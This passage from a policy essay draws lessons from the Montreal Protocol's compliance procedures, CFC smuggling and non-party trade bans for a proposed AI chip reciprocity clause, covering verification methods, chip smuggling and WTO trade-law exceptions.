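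Poland's case shows the limits of such a finding. In the same month that the parties accepted its 1993 data, the committee was considering Poland's request to import more CFCs in 1994 and 1995 than the Protocol allowed, because European supplies were running out. The committee refused. The annual renewal was worthwhile because compliance in one year was little evidence of compliance in the next.

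Later cases mostly involved slow paperwork. UNEP's *Trade with non-parties in compliance with the Protocol*, an index of these decisions, includes Belgium and Portugal, which had not yet ratified the Beijing Amendment. UNEP's *Decision XXIV/2* covered seven more countries, among them Kenya, Ecuador and Bahrain. None was a large producer that claimed to follow the rules while refusing to join. An AI clause might face such a producer as soon as it takes effect.

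### Parties that did not report

Parties to the treaty had to report their production, imports and exports every year, and many did not. By August 1997, only 113 of 161 countries had sent figures for 1995 and 43 had sent them for 1996, according to the OECD. Reporting has improved since then. A 2026 paper for the Implementation Committee counts 197 parties that have reported data for 2024, and 136 of 198 so far for 2025 (UNEP).

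Most of the early gaps in the data were in developing countries, where nobody had ever counted the chemicals. In 1993 the committee invited nine of the most delinquent parties to explain themselves. Six came, and five of the nine supplied the missing figures at the meeting or shortly before it. Threatening a country's funding got faster results. In 1995 the committee recommended that Mauritania lose its developing-country status, and therefore its access to the Multilateral Fund, and Mauritania supplied its figures within days.

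Victor found that in the committee's first five years neither the secretariat nor any party had formally questioned a country's data, and the committee had never checked any, though it had the power to. In 1995 five developing countries were over 0.3 kilograms per person, the limit for qualifying for easier terms. Kuwait then found a typographical error in its halon figures, Lebanon disputed the secretariat's population estimate, and both ended up below the limit. The corrections may have been honest, but the committee had no independent measurements to compare them with.

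### Help before punishment

The parties elect the committee's ten members for two-year terms, aiming for geographical balance. The committee can question governments and make recommendations, but only the Meeting of the Parties can make decisions. A party can also report its own non-compliance. The lawyers who designed the procedure wanted it to be "non-confrontational, conciliatory and co-operative", in the words of their chairman, Patrick Széll, quoted by the OECD. They expected most breaches to come from a lack of money or administrative capacity, and feared that a government put on trial would stop cooperating.

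The gentle design also served the parties' own interests. Many developing countries had joined to avoid the trade ban without knowing how they would meet their obligations, and the treaty allowed no reservations, so they resisted a tougher committee. The United States also became less keen on one because it did not want a ruling on its payments to the Fund. Victor concludes that the Protocol's strict obligations helped produce its weak supervision. He recommends negotiating obligations and supervision together, which the ozone parties ran out of time to do in 1987.

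Russia, the only major CFC producer in the former Soviet Union, was the hardest early case. In 1995 it asked the parties for five extra years on behalf of itself, Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine. The parties sent the request to the committee, which treated it as five countries reporting their own expected breaches. The committee separated the cases, told Russia, Belarus and Ukraine to write plans for returning to compliance, and rejected the first versions as inadequate.

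The committee's leverage came from outside the treaty. The Global Environment Facility, an international fund that was to pay for Russia's conversion, would not release money until the committee approved the plan. Russia had ignored repeated requests even for estimates of its baseline use, but it then supplied the full data.

Trade was the most contentious issue, because Russia had hoped to earn hard currency by selling recycled chemicals abroad. The parties adopted a ban on re-exports of Russian chemicals through other former Soviet states "by consensus", although Russia dissented. Victor found the wording ambiguous about direct sales to developing countries, but it gave other governments grounds for refusing Russian shipments. From July 1996 Russia limited its exports to developing parties and its former Soviet neighbours. It still missed its targets that year, and it stopped making CFCs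 only at the end of 2000, after foreign donors had paid to close the plants. Barrett presents this as a success for the threat to restrict trade, but the sequence suggests that the donors' money mattered at least as much.

The approach has not changed much. In 2025 Israel reported that it had used 4.33 tonnes of HCFCs, weighted by ozone damage, which was above its limit of 1.6 tonnes. The Implementation Committee noted that Israel was preparing a plan of action (UNEP's *List of Implementation Committee recommendations*).

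### Smuggled CFCs

Rich countries had mostly stopped making CFCs by 1996, but millions of their refrigerators and car air conditioners still needed refilling. Substitutes cost more than CFCs, and developing countries could still legally make them. The OECD cites an estimate that illegal trade amounted to 20,000 tonnes a year, but doesn't explain the basis for it. That would be about a tenth of what developing countries were still using.

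The trade ban could not stop CFC smuggling, because it covered only trade with non-parties and nearly every country was by then a party. Smugglers exploited the Protocol's legal exceptions. The Protocol did not count recycled CFCs as new production, so dealers sold new CFCs as recycled ones, and American customs officers found import papers falsified in this way.

To catch evasion, the parties agreed in 1997 that every country must license each import and export of controlled chemicals, starting no earlier than 2000. If the exporter's licences showed 500 tonnes leaving for a country whose own licences showed 300 arriving, officials would know to investigate that trade. The parties also forbade any country that was still producing a chemical after its phase-out deadline to export used or recycled stocks of it. They rejected a proposal to ban trade with parties that failed to set up a licensing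 system, so the licensing rule had no trade penalty of its own.

### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

Air sampling revealed a problem that did not show up in governments' production reports. Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2018 that atmospheric CFC-11 was falling only about half as fast as it had before 2012. The simplest explanation was that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 per cent, even though governments had reported almost no production since 2006.

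In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced much of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, using measuring stations downwind in South Korea and Japan. Emissions from the region were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, which explained at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. The increase came mainly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. The researchers found no significant increase in the other regions they could observe, but large parts of the world had no stations close enough to cover them.

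Meanwhile, the Environmental Investigation Agency sent investigators to Chinese foam makers, several of which admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheap. The parties asked their technical panel to investigate, and its September 2019 report, TEAP (2019), set out the history of CFC-11 production and the data behind it. China inspected factories and shut down illegal producers. By 2019, global and eastern Chinese emissions had returned to roughly their earlier levels, according to two further studies in *Nature* in 2021.

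Lundberg and colleagues count such evidence among the "unprecedented challenges" to the treaty. It is also the best argument for independent measurement. The violation occurred in a party in good standing whose own reports did not reveal it, and about six years passed before anyone published the evidence. The stations could show that someone was emitting and roughly where, but finding the workshops required people on the ground.

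### What would count as a comparable AI law

"Comparable" meant something definite for CFCs, because a non-party's consumption was either under the limit or over it. AI laws have no common unit, and the existing ones regulate different things:

| | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | AI Act, duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, since January 2026 | Interim measures on generative AI, since August 2023 |
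| What triggers the strictest duties | Training with more than 10²⁵ operations, in most cases | Training with more than 10²⁶ operations, and annual revenue above $500 million | Offering the public a service that could sway opinion |
| Main duties | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents | Pass a security assessment, register the algorithm |

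The European law presumes that a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations is risky, while the Californian law does not cover it. California would not qualify under a European reciprocity clause that required Europe's threshold. If the clause instead required states to examine models before public release, China would have a better claim than California, although Chinese officials largely check for forbidden content. A company that keeps a powerful model for its own use can avoid the Chinese measures altogether.

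The Moratorium Act bans chip exports to countries without comparable laws but leaves all this to be worked out later. California's law covers most of the leading American developers, but California cannot join a treaty, and a foreign government would have to decide whether one state's law counts as an American rule.

Drafters could name four duties: reporting large training runs, testing for specified dangers before release, reporting incidents, and securing model weights. Judging compliance with each duty separately would avoid arguments over whole statutes. For each duty, reviewers would check which models the foreign law covers and whether anyone has enforced it. The Montreal Protocol's parties similarly judged membership chemical by chemical. A country that reported incidents but tested nothing could then keep some privileges, such as selling AI services to the parties, and lose others,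 such as buying chips.

### Who decides, and when

Under the Moratorium Act, the US Secretary of Commerce, whose department also promotes American exports, would decide which countries comply. A committee of parties would be harder for one government to pressure. The Montreal Protocol's rule that no country may help write the recommendation on its own case is worth copying, though it would help less in a group of five or six hardware producers, because almost all of them sell to each other. Independent technical staff could prepare the findings, and a large majority could be enough to approve them, so that one friendly government could not protect a country that cheats.

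The Montreal Protocol's practice of trusting first and checking later would be a mistake for AI chips. A non-party that bought CFCs on a false declaration got one year's supply, which leaked away, but a non-party that bought 50,000 AI chips this way would still have most of them several years after the parties found out. The parties should therefore decide whether a country complies before the first delivery, and that finding should lapse every year unless the country sends new data.

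A useful annual return would list the large data centres and their chips, the training runs above the agreed size, the test results, and any penalties the regulator imposed. This would all still be self-reported, like the figures that showed no CFC-11 in China.

### What could stand in for air sampling

CFC-11 ended up in air that any government could sample without permission. Training a model releases nothing comparable, and a finished model fits on a few disks. No instrument can measure the world's total training from outside, so an AI agreement would have to combine partial checks:

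| Check | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Records of chip production and sales | How many chips exist and who first bought them | Resold chips, and chips from factories outside the scheme |
| Satellite images and electricity use | That a large computing site exists and is running | What the computers are doing |
| Data-centre reports on customers | Who rented enough computing for a large run | Work that several customers split between them |
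| Inspections and audits of training logs | Whether a declared run matches its description | Runs that nobody declared |
| Tests of the finished model | Whether it will do specified dangerous things | How the developer trained it, and any model that inspectors never see |
| Protected channels for whistleblowers | Violations that leave no public trace | Anything that staff do not know or dare not report |

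Chip records come closest to the sampling stations, because they give a total to check other figures against. If manufacturers shipped a million chips to the parties and inspectors could find only 900,000, someone would have to account for the rest. But the records would have to be very accurate. With an error of 2 per cent, 20,000 of the million chips could go missing unnoticed, which is as many as the holdout in the earlier example has in total. The same loss every year for five years would come to 100,000 chips, minus any that broke down.

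Electricity use is a cruder check, but it is hard to evade. An H100 draws about 700 watts, or roughly twice that with servers and cooling included, so a cluster of 100,000 would need about 140 megawatts. A government could hardly hide that much demand from a grid operator or a satellite. But it could claim that the site was running weather forecasts or serving chatbots, and only access to the site would show whether that was true.

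Research on such access is ahead of practice. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent approaches: security features built into chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, and three that rely on people, such as whistleblowers. If one failed, others might still catch the violation. They also warn that many of the technologies have not been built or stress-tested. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a more hopeful assessment because physical inspection can often substitute for tools that do not exist. The difficulty would then be political rather than technical, since governments would be letting foreign inspectors into buildings that may also be used for military work.

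The agreed size above which training runs must be reported would also need regular revision, because training methods keep improving and a threshold that catches a dangerous model today could miss an equally dangerous one in a year or two.

### What chip smuggling already shows

American export controls have provided a partial test of this system since 2022. In a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range matters more than the median because smuggling at the low end is a minor problem, while at the high end it could equip several of the training runs in the earlier example. Nobody can narrow the range much without records of where chips go after the first sale.

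Court cases show less about the scale of smuggling but more about its methods. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced charges and a guilty plea over a scheme that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. Workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company, much as dealers in the 1990s passed off new CFCs as recycled ones. The United States has since allowed licensed sales of the H200 to China, so some of these exports would now be legal with a license. Any count of smuggled chips depends on the rules in force that year, and a fall may only reflect looser rules.

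A developer can also evade restrictions by renting chips in a third country, which is easier than smuggling them and never appears in customs records.

### Signs that a clause is failing

No single number would reveal failure, but parties could agree in advance to treat certain patterns as grounds for an inquiry:

- **Exports to small intermediaries surge.** A country with two modest data centres starts buying enough chips for twenty.
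- **The records stop matching.** Exporters' figures exceed importers' figures by a growing margin, or inspectors cannot find a rising share of registered chips.
- **A holdout's models are too good for its hardware.** Better methods or copying could explain this, but so could undeclared computing.
- **Runs cluster just below the reporting threshold**, as borderline countries' figures did around 0.3 kilograms per person.
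- **Allies pass without sending data**, or officials renew last year's finding unread.
- **Nobody is ever in breach.** The ozone parties reported their own violations because they expected help. Silence from every AI developer for several years would more likely mean that reporting is dangerous or pointless.

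## Whether trade law allows such a clause

A government shut out by a reciprocity clause can complain to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers the main trade treaties and settles disputes about them. A ban on trade with non-parties breaks several of the WTO's basic rules, so it is lawful only if it fits an exception. No country ever challenged the ozone ban, so no WTO panel has ruled on whether the ban fit an exception.

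### The rules a trade ban breaks

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), first signed in 1947, governs trade in goods. Article I requires each member to extend any advantage it gives one country's product to the same product from every other member, and the rule covers exports too. The OECD uses methyl chloroform, an ozone-depleting solvent, to show how this rule conflicts with the Montreal Protocol's trade ban. If two WTO members make the solvent and only one has accepted the ozone controls on it, a party to those controls must refuse shipments from the member that hasn't, although the solvent is identical.

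GATT Article XI forbids bans and quotas on imports and exports, with a few exceptions, but lets governments restrict trade through duties and taxes. The Montreal Protocol required bans on both imports from and exports to non-parties. Article XIII requires a government that limits quantities to treat all members' goods alike, which it cannot do under a rule that separates parties from non-parties.

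IISD's *Why Trade Matters in the Plastic–Pollution Treaty Negotiations* concludes that WTO members must treat exports from all countries equally, whether or not those countries have joined an environmental treaty. A legal brief on the same negotiations, *WTO consistency compatibility with Plastics Treaty* (2023), says that WTO principles do not stop states from restricting trade within such a treaty. These conclusions conflict less than they appear to, because IISD's is accurate for the main WTO rules and the brief's is defensible once the exceptions to those rules are considered.

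### The exceptions

Article XX permits measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health". It also permits measures to conserve exhaustible natural resources, if the government restricts its own production or consumption as well. Either way, the government must not apply the measure in a way that discriminates arbitrarily between countries in the same conditions, or use it as a "disguised restriction on international trade".

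The ozone ban had a good case under trade law because the ozone layer is exhaustible, its loss harms health, and the parties were cutting their own use of the chemicals that deplete it. Proving that the ban was necessary would have been harder, because earlier panels had refused to call a measure necessary if a government could reasonably have used one that interfered less with trade.

Article XXI lets a government take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, but only in listed circumstances. The two that matter for AI are trade that directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment and "war or other emergency in international relations".

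### Why nobody challenged the ozone ban

Some of the reasons were legal and would have helped the parties win a case, while others were political and only made a case unlikely. Drafters of an AI clause could reproduce the legal reasons more easily than the political ones.

| Reason | Kind | AI treaty open to all | One country's AI law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders that met the limits could keep trading | Legal | Easy to copy | Possible, but that country would be the judge |
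| The ban rested on an open treaty and international scientific assessments | Mostly legal | Openness is easy, scientific agreement is not | Absent |
| Parties limited their own use | Legal | Easy to copy | Depends on the law |
| Almost every state had joined, and those outside traded little in the chemicals | Political | Absent at first | Absent |
| A complaint would have attacked a treaty that most governments had signed | Political | Grows with membership | Absent |

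The OECD thought that because so many governments had agreed to the Protocol, a panel might presume a measure taken under it was valid and necessary unless the complainant proved otherwise. No panel has had the chance to do so.

Timing mattered too. Until the WTO replaced the GATT system in 1995, a government could block a ruling against it. By the time rulings became hard to block, every country with a large CFC industry had joined the Protocol.

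Governments have also avoided settling the question in general. In 2001 they agreed to negotiate on how WTO rules relate to environmental treaties, but limited the talks to trade among a treaty's parties, according to the WTO's *Compilation of Submissions Under Paragraph 31(i) of the Doha Declaration*. This excluded bans on trade with non-parties, the kind of trade measure most likely to cause a dispute.

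The first legal test of a ban on trade with non-parties could come from the ozone treaty. As the WTO notes, the Kigali Amendment has made the non-party rules matter again, and a WTO member that has not ratified the amendment by 2033 could challenge the amendment's trade ban.

### An open treaty or one country's law

The nearest precedent for a reciprocity clause in a national statute is an American law that barred shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles from fishing nets as the United States did. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. In 1998 the WTO's appeal judges accepted that saving turtles was a legitimate aim under Article XX, but they ruled against the way the United States had applied the law. They objected because American officials had demanded essentially the same programme as their own, and had negotiated seriously with some countries but not with the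 four complainants. The United States then agreed to accept programmes of comparable effectiveness and kept negotiating, and the judges upheld the revised version in 2001.

A single country can therefore make access to its market depend on another's laws, but it has to apply the condition fairly. The Moratorium Act's test of "comparable" laws could meet that standard if officials compared the laws' results and gave every country the same chance to qualify. The current draft is weak because the export ban would begin before the American laws used for comparison existed, and because those laws would have to cover more than safety. A country could test every frontier model rigorously and still lose its chip supply because of its labour policy, and that would be hard to defend as protecting life or health.

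An open treaty avoids much of this, since many governments would have agreed on the standard and any holdout could join. But a treaty among five hardware producers that did not admit others would look more like a cartel than the Montreal Protocol, so the comparison would do little to justify it.

### Chips as goods, computing as a service

Chips are goods, so GATT applies to them. China complained in December 2022 about American controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. The US Trade Representative's page on the case, *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, lists it as pending and shows no panel.

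Jaffe (2026), in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, calls China's dispute over export controls "a surprisingly close call". He found no ruling that export controls break Article I, and thinks Article XI gives China a more promising argument. He also notes that if officials usually deny licences, China can challenge that practice as a rule in itself, without waiting for them to refuse a particular sale. The presumption of denial in MIRI's draft treaty would be open to the same challenge.

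Renting out compute and selling access to a model over the internet are most naturally services, which fall under a separate treaty, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). Its equal-treatment rule protects foreign sellers of services, and it has no general ban on export restrictions like GATT's Article XI. A party that stopped its data centres from renting to a holdout would therefore probably face fewer legal objections than one that blocked chip sales to it. China's complaint is consistent with this reading, because its services claim concerns how the United States administers its rules on what Americans may do for Chinese chipmakers, not unequal treatment under GATS.

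Refusing to buy AI services from a holdout is riskier. It would favour other countries' sellers and break any promise the party had made to open that part of its market. GATS has its own exceptions for health and security. But in a 2005 case over online gambling, the judges accepted that the United States' ban served public morals, and the United States still lost because American law appeared to let domestic companies take remote bets on horse races. A ban on untested foreign models would have the same flaw if domestic companies could sell untested models.

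Nobody has settled how to classify a downloaded model. According to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026), WTO members are still debating whether the rules on goods, services and intellectual property should apply to digital trade. Their agreement not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions lapsed on 30 March 2026, and by May, 60 of the 166 members had agreed on a permanent ban on such duties among themselves. Countries outside that group could now tax a holdout's software at the border instead of banning it. A duty would avoid Article XI, if GATT applies, but charging it only to holdouts would still be unequal treatment.

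### Safety or security

The United States defends its chip controls as security measures and says the WTO has no power to review them. In a letter about the case, the American ambassador, María Pagán, cited the security exceptions in the agreements on goods, services and intellectual property.

For decades, other governments mostly let such claims stand. In 1949 Czechoslovakia objected that American export licensing covered ordinary goods, and warned that practically anything could count as war potential. It lost the vote 17 to 1, and the other governments never examined whether the licences broke Article I.

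Recent panels have been stricter. In a 2019 case over Russia's blocking of goods from Ukraine, the panel decided for itself whether there was an emergency, and found that there was, but left it largely to Russia to judge what its security required. In 2020 another panel accepted that Saudi Arabia faced an emergency in its relations with Qatar, but did not accept that refusing to prosecute a broadcaster that pirated Qatari television plausibly protected Saudi security. In 2022 the United States lost cases over its steel and aluminium tariffs and over labels on goods from Hong Kong. Third World Network, an advocacy group, reported that the steel panel did not find that the tariffs were a response to a war or similar emergency.

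Kim (2025) concludes that panels confine the exception for emergencies to war or a complete severance of relations, and that American subsidies for chip factories would not qualify. That may be too narrow, since the panel in the Russian case also counted heightened tension or crisis as an emergency. Ordinary technological rivalry would still probably not be enough. The exception for military supplies might cover chips sold to an army's laboratories, but it would have to be read more broadly to cover every chip sold to a commercial developer, and Czechoslovakia was already resisting such a reading in 1949.

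Security is the easier defence in an emergency, because the government needs only a plausible link between the ban and its security interests. But a reciprocity clause fits this defence badly. It would stop sales to every country without comparable laws, including close allies, and no government could claim an emergency in its relations with all of them. It would also restore sales to a rival that adopted safety tests, even if the government still feared the rival's army.

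Safety is the better ground for a clause in an open treaty, but it requires more proof. Parties would need evidence that unregulated frontier models threaten life, and governments agree far less about that threat than they did about ozone by 1990. Parties would also have to explain why supervised rental or inspected sales would not be enough. A clause that allowed both would be easier to defend than a total ban. Security is the more natural defence for a ban on selling chips to a military rival, and drafters would do well to keep that ban separate from the clause.

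### What a ruling would be worth

A country that loses a WTO case can stop the ruling from taking effect by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear cases since 2019 because the United States blocks the appointment of judges. The WTO's head, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, said an appealed ruling "goes into the void" (The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026)). Mail & Guardian counts 25 of these appeals. The United States made one in February 2026, after a panel report on China's case against American clean-energy tax credits, according to EIN Presswire's *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles*.

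On 24 November 2026, a group of 132 WTO members failed for the 102nd time to start filling the vacancies on the Appellate Body. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that the United States objected that the body's judges had created new obligations, and cited 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. Members are also discussing whether to make panel rulings final, which would stop losing governments from blocking a ruling by appealing it to a body with no judges.

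Other countries have less freedom than the United States to ignore a ruling. The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* reports that 62 WTO members, accounting for 60.4 per cent of world trade, have joined an interim arrangement that sends appeals to arbitrators. The European Union, Japan and China have joined, but the United States has not. If a chip coalition cut off China, China could obtain a binding ruling against the Netherlands over restrictions on ASML's machines, while the United States could block a similar ruling by appealing to the WTO's defunct Appellate Body. The Dutch and Japanese governments therefore have more reason than the American one to insist on careful drafting.

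Even a final ruling cannot force a government to resume trade. If the loser does not comply, the WTO can authorise the winner to retaliate with trade restrictions of its own. China could also retaliate without waiting for a ruling, so a coalition has to weigh that risk whether or not trade law allows the clause.

### The charge of protectionism

Opponents of reciprocity clauses say that governments would use them to protect their own industries. China already says this about the American chip controls. According to Jaffe, China's complaint quotes the American export control statute, which names leadership in science and technology among its aims.

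The charge is somewhat persuasive, because one purpose of a reciprocity clause is to protect firms whose governments regulated first. It is most persuasive against a ban on importing AI services, which would shift customers to domestic developers. A ban on exporting chips reduces domestic chip makers' sales, though it may still help domestic AI developers by slowing their rivals. A measure can have such benefits and still be lawful, but the parties would have to show that they had distinguished between countries on safety grounds.

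An objection based on trade law can also defeat a clause before it reaches a court. In negotiations on a plastics treaty, a small group including India, Iran and Russia helped keep trade measures out of the December 2024 draft, according to IEEFA, an energy research institute. Opponents argued, among other things, that the measures would conflict with WTO agreements.

By binding their own developers first, drafters can answer much of the charge that the clause favours domestic industry. When the United States, the European Union and Japan challenged China's limits on exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, China defended its quotas as conservation. It lost in 2014, largely because the quotas favoured its own industry over foreign buyers. An AI coalition that withheld chips for safety while its own developers trained without limits would face the same objection.

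The exemption for complying non-parties matters just as much. Slides published by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, describe a version for plastics that would permit trade if a non-party could show that it applies and enforces equivalent standards. Having independent staff decide whether a non-party meets the standards would also weaken accusations of protectionism. Parties should publish the criteria before applying them, give written reasons for a refusal and allow a prompt review. In its complaint, China accuses the United States of imposing licence requirements on some companies before publishing them, and of failing to provide impartial review.

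Parties can agree to settle disputes among themselves through the treaty's own procedures, but that agreement would not bind a holdout. The safest way to restrict trade with holdouts is to obtain a waiver from the WTO. In 2003, WTO members granted one for a scheme against conflict diamonds, in which participants trade rough diamonds only with one another. The waiver suspended Articles I, XI and XIII for the scheme. However, members normally decide on waivers by consensus, so a holdout that belonged to the WTO could object.
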